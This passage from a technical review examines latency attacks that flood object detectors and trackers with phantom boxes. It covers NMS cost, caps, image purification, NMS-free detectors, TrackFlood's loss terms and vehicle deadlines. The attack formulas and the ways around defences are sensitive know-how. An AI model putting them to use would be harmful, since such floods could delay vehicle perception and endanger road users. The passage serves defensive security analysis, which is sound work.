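An emission cap could save time if NMS stopped as soon as it had kept 300 boxes, which is possible because the greedy procedure outputs boxes in order of score. With 25,200 candidates, it would then make at most about 7.5 million comparisons instead of 317.5 million. But the routine that Ultralytics uses, from PyTorch's torchvision library, finds every surviving box before the software shortens the list. In a text generator, by contrast, a limit on output always limits the work too, because each new piece of text requires another step.

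### Ten detections instead of 300

Monteuuis and colleagues tested a lower *max_det* as a defence. They considered the original attack studies' setting of 30,000 unrealistic for most applications. With such a high setting, NMS returned 24,381 boxes for one attacked image in *Overload*. The default setting would have limited the output to 300.

With *max_det* at 300, between 152 and 300 boxes remained after NMS, depending on the attack. Lowering *max_det* to 10 reduced this to between 6 and 8. Clean images gave 6 boxes at the higher setting and 5 at the lower one.

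Gu and colleagues object that this result doesn't show how fast NMS ran. With a cap of 10, no count can exceed 10, whether NMS has processed 80 candidates or 25,000. The high original setting of *max_det* doesn't invalidate the earlier NMS timings either, because the cap is applied after the delay has occurred. The setting does matter for claims about trackers, which would receive far fewer phantoms under the default.

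Overload's tests with different IoU thresholds showed that the number of boxes surviving NMS predicts running time poorly. EVADE uses this count because, unlike a running time, it can be compared across computers. Gu and colleagues agree with that reasoning but would count the candidates that enter NMS instead.

The range of 6 to 8 is also puzzling, because an attack that filled all 300 places in the list of boxes should have scored 10 under a cap of 10. The two measurements may have used different images or counted the boxes differently.

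The lower cap does offer the next stage some protection. It worked the same way against four attacks with different objectives, without any need to identify them. But a tracker can still accumulate phantoms over many frames, as SlowTrack showed with a cap of 500. A limit of 10 would also be dangerous in traffic, because a busy junction can easily contain more than ten cars and pedestrians. Monteuuis and colleagues chose 10 to match the largest number of objects in individual COCO images, and even on their clean images, the count fell from 6 to 5.

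### Cleaning the image before detection

Two other defences alter the image before it reaches the detector. JPEG compression, which many camera systems already use to save space, discards some of the fine detail that often contains perturbations. PDM-Pure, which was not designed to prevent delays, reconstructs a cleaner version of the image using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise.

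These are the numbers of boxes after NMS that Gu and colleagues report from EVADE:

| Defence | YOLOv8n | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Pure | 5 for all four attacks | 4 to 5 on YOLOv8x and YOLOv12n |
| JPEG compression | Near the clean count for three attacks, 55 for Overload | Less consistent, with 64 for Daedalus on YOLOv12n |

Without a defence, the attacks left 152 to 300 boxes on YOLOv8n. PDM-Pure reduced the count to that of clean images processed the same way.

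The final count is better evidence here than it was for *max_det*. Cleaning the image changes the detector's input, so it probably reduces the number of candidates before NMS begins. Schoof and colleagues measured such a reduction directly in their resizing defence.

A vehicle would also have to run the defence within its deadline, and the box counts do not measure the defence's running time. JPEG compression is fast, but a diffusion model is a large network and could add more delay than the attack would have caused.

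EVADE also did not test an attacker who expects the defence and includes it in the optimisation. When DetStorm and SlowPerception tested such attackers against other image filters, the adapted patterns restored most of the flood unless the filtering was strong enough to damage ordinary accuracy. EVADE's results therefore show that today's published perturbations are fragile when an attacker runs the code unchanged, but they are much weaker evidence about an attacker who studies the product first.

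### Time limits and constant-time NMS

The usual time limit used against latency attacks, as Chen and colleagues describe it, checks the clock after each image is finished and skips the rest of the batch if time has run out. It does not interrupt NMS partway through an image. If a server processes eight images together and the first is an attack, it returns a result for that image but may return none for the other seven. The next batch also has to wait until the current one is finished. A camera system that processes one frame at a time gains nothing from this limit, because there are no other images to skip.

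Developers also have to choose a new limit for each device, since a time that is normal on a Jetson might be a sign of trouble on a desktop GPU. Gu and colleagues class these limits separately from caps because they restrict time directly, though this can leave results missing or partial.

Researchers first explored constant-time NMS, which would take the same time for every image, to stop response times from leaking information. If more candidates make NMS slower, an outsider who can time the responses learns something about the detector's internal state and can use it to improve an attack on a model whose scores are hidden. Chen and colleagues note that such an attacker would struggle to distinguish the effect of a successful change to the image from ordinary fluctuations in the machine's speed.

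It would also remove the attacker's control over the delay, but only by making every image take as long as the slowest one. For YOLOv5s on the Jetson NX, even an image of an empty street would take nearly 300 milliseconds. The idea is practical only if an admission cap first shortens the slowest case. With a cap of about 4,000 candidates, the constant time might be about 19 milliseconds. Gu and colleagues add that a fixed number of operations still doesn't guarantee a fixed time, since memory access and competition from other programs vary.

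### Whether caps help the attacker

Chen et al. and Wang et al. had objected to caps because they can discard real objects, and *Phantom Sponges* suggested that caps might even help an attacker. The number of real objects lost to a cap before NMS depends on the phantoms' scores, as it does with the limit on final detections. Suppose a street scene gives 80 genuine candidates with scores above 0.5, and an attack adds 20,000 phantoms with scores of about 0.26. A cap of 4,000 keeps the highest scores, so all 80 genuine candidates enter NMS. If the phantoms score 0.95 instead, they can fill all 4,000 places. Many phantoms from Phantom Sponges would probably rank low, while those from Daedalus and Overload could rank higher. An attacker who knew about the cap could aim for high scores.

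In that case, the result arrives on time but is wrong because the cap has dropped real objects. Gu and colleagues recommend measuring dropped objects as well as latency, because an attack that makes a system miss real objects still does harm when the output is on time. But a capped detector should be compared with an uncapped one under the same flood. An undefended detector under the strongest Phantom Sponges setting finds only 18% of the original objects, and it reports them late. A cap could remove some of that 18%, but it would deliver the result in time for another sensor or a safety system to respond.

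Gu and colleagues also think a cap has an advantage over defences that try to recognise an attack. An attacker can search for inputs that a recognition system misclassifies, but a cap does not classify inputs, so it cannot be fooled in that way. Its drawback is that it also applies to ordinary images that exceed the limit. On roads, engineers can estimate how many objects a camera might plausibly see and set the limit well above normal traffic. An attacker may still stay within the limit at every stage and overload the system with the combined work, so a cap on NMS does not protect the whole pipeline.

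### The authors' own attacks and defences

Many of the people in this dispute have designed an attack or a defence that it concerns. Jean-Philippe Monteuuis and Jonathan Petit, two of EVADE's three authors, also co-wrote DetStorm and, with Wang and colleagues, CP-Freezer. The latter paper lists both men as employees of the chipmaker Qualcomm. (EVADE's other author, Cong Chen, is not one of the Chens who wrote *Overload*.)

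"Just fantasy" is hard to read as a dismissal of all latency attacks, since both of their earlier papers report delays of seconds. EVADE left out DetStorm because it had no public code, even though two of EVADE's authors had helped create it. The verdict therefore rests on four attacks that alter image files, and on a single family of detectors.

On the other side, Zonghua Gu is the first author of TrackShield and also worked on *TrackFlood*, which proposes a cap between detector and tracker. Both defences use admission caps. Gu and colleagues favour such caps in their reply and cite TrackShield as the first direct evidence that one limits the work of the stage it protects.

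The older objections to caps also come from interested parties. Two of the teams had designed the attacks that a cap would weaken, and Wang and colleagues were proposing adversarial training as an alternative. But anyone can check the order of steps in the Ultralytics code, and the attackers' own papers report the same failures to transfer between models.

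## TrackFlood: detectors that do not use non-maximum suppression

A cap on candidates limits how long NMS can take, but some newer detectors avoid the delay by not running NMS. *TrackFlood* (September 2026), which shares several authors with TrackShield, found that such a detector keeps its speed under attack, but the phantoms still reach the tracker and slow it down. The slowdown is mild at the usual limit on perturbation size.

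### Teaching YOLO to give one box per object

Most YOLO models produce duplicates because training marks several candidates as correct for each object. Marking only one would avoid the duplicates, but the network would learn from fewer examples and become less accurate.

*YOLOv10* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combined the two methods by giving the network two heads. The many-box head learns from several correct candidates per object and the one-box head learns from only one, and both help train the visual features they share. After training, YOLOv10 discards the many-box head. The one-box head has learned to give a high score to only one candidate per object, so the software can skip NMS.

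To choose the correct candidates, training ranks those centred inside the object by

√(class score) × IoU⁶,

where the IoU is with the object's true box. A candidate with a score of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.9 gets 0.48, while one with a score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8 gets only 0.25. Both heads use the same formula, so the candidate that the one-box head should pick is also the many-box head's best example.

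YOLO26 has the same two heads. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how training gradually shifts emphasis from the many-box head to the one-box head, which returns at most 300 boxes per image.

### Where DETR uses Hungarian matching

The DETR ("Detection Transformer") family of detectors began with *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* by Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), which replaced the dense grid of candidates with a small, fixed set of queries. Each query is a list of numbers that the network turns into either one box or "no object". The network passes information between queries, which helps it avoid reporting the same object twice. RT-DETR, a faster version by Zhao and colleagues, selects the 300 most promising features in the image as its starting queries.

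During training, the Hungarian algorithm pairs each labelled object with a different query, choosing the set of pairs in which the queries' predictions best match the objects' classes and box positions overall. If a model has 100 queries and the image contains 7 labelled objects, the algorithm pairs 7 queries with objects, and the other 93 learn to predict "no object".

DETR does not run this matching on new images, as Gu and colleagues point out in their survey, so an attacker cannot slow it down there. The matching compares predictions with the right answers, and a new image comes without any. People often assume otherwise, which is an easy mistake because many trackers do run the Hungarian algorithm on every frame.

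### Why the number of objects no longer matters

For a 640 by 640 image, YOLOv10 and YOLO26 always evaluate 8,400 positions, and RT-DETR always processes 300 queries. An attack can raise the scores but cannot add positions or queries, and no later step inside the detector compares every pair of boxes.

In the supplement to their Underload study, Wang and colleagues timed DETR and RT-DETR on images with up to 100 objects, which they made by arranging single-object pictures in grids. Each detector took about the same time regardless of the number of objects, both on a desktop graphics card and on a Jetson Orin NX. The team called these results preliminary, and the images contained real objects rather than phantoms.

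The same study argued in 2024 that NMS-free detectors were still far from real-time speed on small devices. In the TrackFlood tests, however, a large RT-DETR model and the ByteTrack tracker together processed 99% of lightly perturbed frames within about 19 milliseconds each on a Jetson AGX Orin. The AGX Orin is also an embedded device, though it is more powerful than the Orin NX.

Some DETR variants, however, save time on easy images by dropping queries or skipping layers, and an attacker might be able to prevent this. Gu and colleagues list such possibilities as untested conjectures.

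### NMS-free models in use

A product built on YOLO26 may still run NMS. The model keeps its many-box head as an option because that head is usually slightly more accurate, but its 8,400 candidates need NMS. Some devices also lack the operation that selects the top 300 boxes, and when a developer converts YOLO26 for one of them, the software automatically switches to the NMS version. The product would then have the same maximum number of candidates as YOLOv8, so developers who rely on the absence of NMS should check the converted model.

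In June 2026, Jocher and colleagues wrote that most detectors based on convolutional networks, the group that includes YOLO, still relied on NMS. They also called YOLO the most widely deployed family of real-time detectors in industry. They work for Ultralytics, which develops YOLO26, and they gave no count of systems in service to support either statement. New projects that keep YOLO26's default settings will avoid NMS, but existing products based on YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 will continue to use it until someone replaces the model.

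### The flood and spread terms

TrackFlood assumes white-box access and an attacker who can alter the digital image between the camera and the detector. The attack needs gradients for the confidence scores, but the standard software returns only the final boxes, without gradients. The team therefore read the scores just before the software selects those boxes, which gave them 8,400 scores for each YOLO model and 300 for RT-DETR.

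For the YOLO models, the attack maximises

flood + 0.1 × spread.

The flood term approximates the number of boxes above the confidence threshold of 0.25. A real count has no useful gradient, so each box instead contributes

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−50 × (score − 0.25))).

The paper illustrates this with four boxes:

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Sum of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.90 | |
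| w before | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Score after | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.92 | |
| w after | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.9 |

The flood term changes little when a box's score rises from 0.90 to 0.92, so the attack concentrates on boxes near the threshold. This focus worked poorly on RT-DETR. For that model, TrackFlood uses a term that pushes every query's score towards 0.55, including those far below the threshold.

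The spread term is the variance of the box centres' horizontal and vertical positions. In the paper's example, four boxes at horizontal positions 48, 50, 51 and 52 (variance about 2) merge into one track, while boxes at 10, 40, 60 and 90 (variance 850) create four tracks and four times the matching work.

This reasoning is not entirely convincing, because a typical tracker starts a new track for every unmatched detection, even if two detections are close together. ByteTrack does remove duplicate tracks at the end of each frame, as Gu and colleagues explain in *TrackShield*, but only after matching. Variance is also an imperfect measure of spread, because two tight clusters at opposite edges of the image score higher than evenly spaced boxes. The team did not run the attack without the spread term, so the term's contribution is unknown.

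### Mild at the standard limit, severe in the stress test

The team tested the smallest versions of YOLOv10 and YOLO26 and a large RT-DETR on KITTI, a public collection of driving videos. For each detector, they computed a universal perturbation and applied it to 593 other frames. The standard limit of 8/255 allowed each colour value to change by up to 3.1% of its full range. A stress test at 32/255 allowed changes of up to 12.5%, which people would often notice.

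The detectors' own running time stayed between 0.99 and 1.01 times normal at every limit. The table shows the median combined time for detector and tracker as a multiple of the clean time. The figures in brackets are the share of frames that missed a 33-millisecond deadline.

| Detector and tracker | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, ByteTrack | 1.47 (0%) | 2.59 (0%) | 6.90 (62%) |
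| YOLOv10, OC-SORT | 2.11 (0%) | 4.37 (17%) | 13.54 (100%) |
| YOLO26, ByteTrack | 1.18 (0%) | 3.08 (0%) | 3.10 (0%) |
| YOLO26, OC-SORT | 1.37 (0%) | 5.17 (69%) | 5.09 (72%) |
| RT-DETR, ByteTrack | 1.09 (0%) | 1.41 (0%) | 1.90 (26%) |
| RT-DETR, OC-SORT | 1.11 (0%) | 1.51 (14%) | 2.19 (78%) |

With ByteTrack, the attack at 8/255 made the pipelines 1.09 to 1.47 times slower and caused no missed deadlines. The largest slowdown, 13.54 times, needed a perturbation four times as strong and a different tracker. The measured times exclude preparing the image and decoding the detector's output, so a complete system would have less time to spare before each deadline but a smaller relative slowdown.

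YOLO26 barely slowed further when the perturbation limit rose above 16/255 because the number of boxes almost stopped growing. It output 88 boxes per frame at 16/255 and 98 at 32/255, while YOLOv10 went from 65 to 238. Even 238 boxes would be a small flood for NMS, but a tracker keeps unmatched tracks for many frames, so they accumulate.

The tracker BoT-SORT did miss deadlines at 8/255, mostly because it corrects for camera movement by analysing the whole image, which took about 12 to 21 milliseconds per frame regardless of the number of boxes. With RT-DETR as the detector, it already missed 70% of deadlines at 4/255, where the attack had almost no effect, and 85% at 8/255. In a separate test with YOLOv10, the same flood slowed BoT-SORT by a factor of 3.08 without this correction and 1.23 with it. The factor was smaller with the correction only because the tracker was already slow before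 the attack.

The evidence that the patterns work on new video is limited. The 593 test frames come from a split of pooled footage, so some may closely resemble the frames used to compute the patterns. The team also tested four complete drives that it had kept separate, where the average slowdown with ByteTrack was 1.14× for YOLO26, 1.29× for YOLOv10 and 1.05× for RT-DETR. But all of this video comes from KITTI, and EVADE found that earlier universal patterns failed when moved to another dataset.

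### RT-DETR in sparse and crowded scenes

RT-DETR has only 300 queries that could become phantoms, while the YOLO models have 8,400 positions. On the drive with the fewest objects, the attack made ByteTrack only 1.06 times slower behind RT-DETR. In busier scenes, RT-DETR already reports many more boxes than the small YOLO models, and the attack adds to this larger number. These are the results at 8/255 on the 593 frames, which the team chose from relatively crowded footage:

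| Detector | Boxes per frame, clean → attacked | Tracker time | Tracker slowdown | Whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 6.0 → 9.1 | 2.35 → 2.93 ms | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| YOLOv10 | 5.9 → 14.2 | 2.26 → 3.60 ms | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| RT-DETR | 22.8 → 65.4 | 3.06 → 6.80 ms | 2.22 | 1.22 |

The team conclude that RT-DETR causes the greatest tracker overload in crowded scenes. This holds for the tracker in this test but not for the whole pipeline, because RT-DETR takes up most of the time per frame and does not slow down.

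The ranking is not stable, even for the tracker. On the most crowded of the four complete drives, ByteTrack slowed by a factor of 2.28 when it ran on RT-DETR's output and 3.54 when it ran on YOLOv10's. Another RT-DETR pattern, computed under the same limit and tested on the same 593 frames, produced only 36.8 boxes per frame instead of 65.4. The pipeline figures in the earlier table differ because they come from this second set of patterns. The comparison also uses a large RT-DETR but the smallest YOLO models, so model size may explain some of the difference in box counts.

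The more reliable finding is that tracker delay depends on how many boxes the detector reports, and that a 300-query limit does not keep this number low enough to protect the tracker.

### A cap between detector and tracker

As a defence, the team placed an admission cap between the detector and the tracker. It passes on only the highest-scoring boxes, up to a fixed number per frame. Another version divides the image into regions and admits up to three boxes from each, so that scattered phantoms cannot fill every place. The team tested both versions with ByteTrack at 8/255.

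| Detector | Cap | Clean detections admitted | Pipeline slowdown under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 100% | 1.08 |
| RT-DETR | 40 | 97% | 1.07 |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06 |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01 |
| RT-DETR | 3 per region | 33% | 1.04 |
| YOLO26 | None | 100% | 1.17 |
| YOLO26 | 15 | 100% | 1.16 |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10 |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03 |
| YOLO26 | 3 per region | 88% | 1.09 |

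The strictest caps reduced the slowdown to between 1.01 and 1.03, but RT-DETR, capped at 10, then kept only 42% of its detections on clean frames, and YOLO26 kept 67%. This is a poor trade at 8/255, where the attack delayed RT-DETR by 8% and caused it no missed deadlines.

On RT-DETR, the regional cap did worse than the cap of 10 by both measures. Real objects on a road tend to cluster, so a limit per region removes many of them, while phantoms spread across the image can still pass the cap in other regions.

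A looser cap might be more useful against a stronger flood, but the team did not test the defence above 8/255. At 32/255, YOLOv10 output 238 boxes per frame. A cap of 15 would cut that to about the number it output under the mild attack, when the pipeline with ByteTrack missed no deadlines. The cap would probably admit nearly all clean detections in this footage, which averaged about six per frame, although a busy city street could contain more than 15 objects.

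The team measured the share of clean detections admitted, but not how many real objects the system still tracks under attack. They also did not test an attacker who knows about the cap. False tracks can still accumulate despite the cap, up to about 300 when it is set to 10. The team suggest combining the cap with TrackShield to limit this, but have not tested the combination.

A simpler filter might remove part of the flood with little extra computation. Many of the phantoms were classified as chairs, umbrellas and other objects that a driving system does not need to track, so the system could discard those classes before they reach the tracker. An attacker could respond by producing only phantom cars and pedestrians, but the team did not test how large that flood would be.

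## When added delay becomes a missed deadline or a crash

In one TrackFlood test, the tracker became 2.2 times slower, but the whole pipeline took only 22% longer. To judge how a slowdown in one stage affects a vehicle, we need to know what share of the pipeline's normal running time that stage takes, when the result is due, and what the vehicle does if the result is late.

### From one stage to the whole pipeline

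Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for the first of these. If a stage takes a share f of the normal time and an attack makes it A times slower, the whole pipeline becomes

1 + f × (A − 1)

times slower. The formula assumes that the stages run one after another and that the other stages keep their normal speed.

In the *Phantom Sponges* video test, NMS took 3 of the 24.7 milliseconds that a clean frame needed, so f is about 0.12. Under attack, NMS took 40.5 milliseconds, so A is 13.5. The formula gives a slowdown of 1 + 0.12 × 12.5, or about 2.5, which matches the measured rise from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds per frame.

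The same formula shows how strong an attack has to be. If a clean frame takes time T and the deadline is D, an attacked frame is late when (1 + f × (A − 1)) × T is greater than D. Solving for A gives

A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f.

In this test, NMS had to become 3.9 times slower for a frame to miss a 33.3-millisecond deadline, and 26 times slower for it to miss a 100-millisecond deadline. The attack made NMS 13.5 times slower, so the frame took 62.2 milliseconds, missing the first deadline but meeting the second.

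Groundswell shows why A must be the increase in NMS's running time rather than in the number of candidates. The attack multiplied the number of candidates by 188, but according to the timings of Xia and colleagues, NMS became only 18 times slower. Before the attack, NMS took 1.7 of the pipeline's 15.2 milliseconds. Setting A to 188 would therefore predict a pipeline 22 times slower, while setting it to 18 predicts a factor of 2.9. The measured factor was 2.7, because the rest of the pipeline happened to run about 3 milliseconds faster in the attacked test.

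For SlowTrack, Ma and colleagues reported increases relative to the clean time, or A − 1, so dividing the pipeline's increase by the tracker's gives f, tracking's share of the clean pipeline time. The average increases, 28.4 times for the pipeline and 453.8 times for the tracker, suggest a share of about 6%, but it varied widely. On an RTX 2080 Ti, it was about 2% for FairMOT on driving video and 43% for BoT-SORT on street video. The attack increased tracking time by 2,261 times its clean value for FairMOT and only 59 times for BoT-SORT, but the increases for the whole pipelines were much closer, at 48 and 25 times.

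Based on these figures, SORT with YOLOv5 needed about 21 milliseconds per clean frame of the street videos on that card, FairMOT 44, ByteTrack about 60 and BoT-SORT 156. Three of the four pipelines would miss a 33.3-millisecond deadline even without an attack. SORT would miss it if its tracking became about four times slower, and would miss a 100-millisecond deadline at about 18 times slower. SlowTrack made SORT's tracking 226 times slower, so SORT would miss both deadlines.

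### The attacks compared

Every attack below assumes detailed knowledge of the detector or control over its training. The second column lists what else the attacker needs. Each team measured slowdown by comparing attacked and clean times on its own equipment, so the slowdowns can't be used to rank the attacks.

| Attack | Access needed | Stage slowed | Pipeline slowdown | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
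| Phantom Sponges | Altered camera frames | NMS | 2.5× | Stored video |
| Overload | Prepared images | NMS | 10× | Stored images on a Jetson NX |
| Groundswell | Altered camera frames | NMS | 1.6× to 2.7× | Stored images |
| SlowTrack | Altered camera frames | Tracker | 29× on average | Stored video, then a driving simulator |
| TrackFlood, ByteTrack | Altered camera frames | Tracker | 1.1× to 1.5× at the standard limit | Stored video on a Jetson AGX Orin |
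| SlowPerception | A projector at the scene | Tracker | From 0.01–0.08 s to 0.9–4.7 s | Parking-lot recordings, then a simulator |
| DetStorm | A projector at the scene | NMS and tracker | 6× to 55×, depending on the device | Road recordings, then a simulator |
| CP-Freezer | A vehicle in the sharing network | NMS | 24× to over 80× | Simulated data on a stationary car's computer |
| SlowLiDAR | Altered LiDAR data | NMS | 4× for PointPillars, 86× for PIXOR | Stored data |
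| Bit flips | A program on the victim's computer | NMS | 4× to 33×, probably for NMS alone | Stored images |
| Detector Collapse | Control of training | NMS | 22× | Stored images |

In none of these tests did an attack delay a car that was driving itself.

### Where a deadline comes from

A system that takes longer than the 33.3 milliseconds between frames falls behind its camera. *AutoCast* (2021), which describes a system for sharing sensor data between vehicles, likewise derives a deadline of 100 milliseconds from sensors running at 10 frames a second. *Beyond Planning* (2026) uses a deadline of 50 milliseconds for a driving system that updates 20 times a second.

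One car can have several such limits. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes a configuration of Autoware in which a timer starts camera and LiDAR perception every 100 milliseconds. The part that works out the car's position has a deadline of 20 milliseconds, and the controller runs every 30 milliseconds.

Designers can also derive the deadline for perception from how quickly the vehicle must react. *Accurate, Low-Latency Visual Perception for Autonomous Racing* (2020) calculates that its car must respond within 350 milliseconds of a traffic cone coming into view. Later stages need 150 milliseconds, which leaves 200 for perception. For road vehicles, *COLA* (2023) cites an expected reaction time of under 150 milliseconds, compared with 700 to 1,500 for human drivers. The vehicle's reaction time includes everything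 up to the driving decision, so perception gets only part of it.

The attacked frame in the Phantom Sponges test would therefore miss the 33.3- and 50-millisecond deadlines but meet the 100- and 200-millisecond ones.

### Delay as distance

A car keeps moving while its computer works. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, give the stopping distance as

v² / (2a) + v × L,

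where v is the speed, a the strongest braking the car can manage and L the delay between sensing and acting.

A car moving at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) travels 1.1 metres in the 37.5 milliseconds that Phantom Sponges added, and 75 metres in the 2.5-second delay reported for SlowPerception. If it then brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared, it needs another 60 metres to stop, so the longer delay more than doubles its stopping distance. However, SlowPerception's delay comes from parking-lot scenes. At 5 metres a second, a car travels 12.5 metres in 2.5 seconds, which is still enough to hit something in a parking lot.

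We can also solve the formula for the longest delay that still lets the car stop in time. If a stationary obstacle is 80 metres ahead, the car above has 20 metres to spare, or 0.67 seconds. At 62 metres, the same car with the same computer has only 0.07 seconds.

*Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) sets a processing deadline that changes with the scene. It predicts where each nearby road user will go and finds the longest processing time that would still let the car brake without a collision. Each camera's deadline is the shortest one among the road users in its view. In nine simulated scenarios, an NVIDIA driving system could avoid collisions while processing at most 36% of the frames it would handle at 30 frames a second. A moderate slowdown may therefore be harmless on a quiet road but dangerous when another car cuts in.

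The method also accounts for the several frames a perception system needs to confirm a new object. Hsiao and colleagues assumed five frames, and in their formula each extra millisecond per frame adds six milliseconds to the reaction time. On that assumption, the 37.5 milliseconds from Phantom Sponges would become 225 milliseconds, and the 1.1 metres would become 6.8 metres.

A vehicle's level of automation therefore does not determine the deadline. The levels from 0 to 5 defined by the standards body SAE International describe how a person and a system divide the driving. A shuttle at walking pace and a lorry on a motorway can both be Level 4. Gu and colleagues list speed, sensor rate, braking distance, system architecture and control policy among the factors that determine an acceptable delay. Xia and colleagues cite only a trade-press article for their 30-millisecond limit.

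### Ceilings, queues and shared processors

Some attacks cannot delay a frame enough to make it miss its deadline. When Xia and colleagues tested YOLOv8s on an RTX 3090, a clean frame took 12.8 milliseconds, including 1.5 for NMS. NMS would have to take 22 milliseconds for the frame to miss a 33.3-millisecond deadline. The largest NMS time they measured on this model was 6.7 milliseconds, with 7,200 candidates. If the time grows with the square of the count, all 8,400 candidates would take about 9 milliseconds, and the frame would still finish on time on that computer.

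When frames run late, the effect depends largely on whether the software queues or drops them. Suppose a camera delivers a frame every 33.3 milliseconds and each takes 62.2 milliseconds to process. If the software queues every frame, the delay grows by 28.9 milliseconds with each one, and after a second of video the results are 0.9 seconds old. If it skips every second frame, each result still takes 62.2 milliseconds, but the car relies on it until the next one arrives 66.7 milliseconds later. By then the information is 129 milliseconds old, compared with 58 normally. An attack can therefore keep the processing time of each frame under 100 milliseconds and still push the age of the data over a 100-millisecond limit.

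A pipeline can also drop too much data. Gu and colleagues describe AESOP, an attack on pipelines made of several models. When they added defences such as limited buffers, the pipeline either became very slow or dropped 96.7% of its data.

A tracker can stay slow after an attack ends because false tracks remain in memory. In the TrackShield tests, ByteTrack kept unmatched tracks for 30 frames, and an attacked frame took nearly 0.2 seconds. Thirty frames last one second at 30 frames a second, but they would last more than five seconds at the attacked speed. Recovery should be somewhat shorter than that, because the system would speed up as the tracks expired. Gu and colleagues recommend that researchers report this recovery time and the number of consecutive missed deadlines.

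The formula's assumption that other stages keep their speed can also fail. In the example in *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), the whole system's response time rose more steeply once LiDAR perception took over 100 milliseconds. Yano and Azumi stress that programs in a car compete for processors and memory. A flooded camera pipeline might therefore delay the program that tracks the car's own position.

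An attack on a shared cloud service, described by Gu and colleagues, suggests how large such side effects can be. The service was already near capacity. When demand rose by a factor of only 2.16, response times for the slowest 1% of other users' requests rose by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8. Nobody has measured the equivalent effect for phantom flooding in a vehicle.

### Why ordinary images cannot reveal the worst case

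Engineers who build real-time systems plan around the worst-case execution time, the longest that a program can take on a given computer. They often estimate it by running the program on many recorded inputs and adding a safety margin to the longest time. Yano and Azumi warn that this can underestimate the true maximum, because running time varies with the scene, the state of the hardware and whatever else is running.

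With NMS the underestimate can be severe, because ordinary images produce far fewer candidates than the detector can output. In the main Overload test, no clean image listed had more than 234 candidates, while YOLOv5 can produce 25,200. An engineer who took the 3 milliseconds from the Phantom Sponges video test and doubled it for safety would allow 6 milliseconds, but the attack required 40.5.

Some engineers use probabilities instead and accept, say, that one frame in a million will exceed a time limit, which at 30 frames a second is about one late frame every nine hours of driving. But this estimate holds only for frames like those in the tests. An attacker looks for the rare inputs that produce slow frames and can then deliver them 30 times a second.

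Testing with known attacks helps, but it doesn't establish a maximum time either, because the worst case may be longer than any attack has produced. Gu and colleagues point out that engineers have to analyse the permitted inputs, the software and how the computer schedules its work to prove an upper limit.

Yano and Azumi suggest modelling scene-dependent running time as an explicit function of the scene, and using probabilities only for the remaining variation. For NMS, the natural input to that function is the number of candidates, which an admission cap would limit to a fixed maximum.

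### Stopping safely or acting on old data

When a result is late, the simplest software keeps applying the last command. Weng and Yun tested this in the driving simulator CARLA, with a network that turns camera images directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. They did 12 runs for each combination of network setting and delay.

| Delay | Routes completed | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
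| Up to 100 ms | 92% to 100% | 0% to 25% |
| 200 ms | 0% to 8% | 83% to 100% |

Performance broke down at around 150 milliseconds. At delays of 100 milliseconds and above, the team also lengthened the interval between commands to match the delay, so the car was both acting on older information and correcting itself less often. The exact threshold is specific to this network and these routes. In DetStorm's simulated junction, the critical delay was 270 milliseconds. But when the threshold is sharp, an added delay that is harmless to a fast system can be disastrous for one already close to its limit.

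The effect of a delay also depends on what the controller does between perception updates. *Beyond Planning* compares two versions of a driving system whose perception runs at a reduced rate. When the car held its last command until the next update, its driving collapsed at five updates a second. The driving score hardly changed when a fast control path, which took less than half a millisecond per cycle, kept adjusting the commands between updates. Such a path can keep a car in its lane for a while, but no controller can brake for a pedestrian who has not yet appeared in the perception output.

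The other option is to stop. Autoware has a minimal-risk manoeuvre, an emergency stop that relies on dead reckoning, which estimates the car's position from its own measured motion. Suppose the car from the earlier example is travelling at 30 metres a second. If it brakes after 100 milliseconds without a perception result, it stops after 63 metres. If it waits 2.5 seconds for the result before braking, it needs 135 metres. Gu and colleagues note that a safe-stop policy could turn a delay like SlowTrack's into a loss of service instead of a collision.

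A fallback has to keep working while the rest of the system is overloaded. Autoware keeps copies of the necessary software on both the main computer and a separate control unit, and Yano and Azumi argue that the emergency stop must have guaranteed priority. The fallback also has to start at the right moment, because a system that detects a missed deadline too late has no time to react safely, while one that reacts too early stops unnecessarily. During phantom flooding, the software can get an early warning by counting the candidates before NMS starts and estimating whether NMS will finish in time.

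A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. Stopping also helps an attacker who only wants to immobilise the vehicle, and a very cautious fallback reduces the delay that attacker has to cause.
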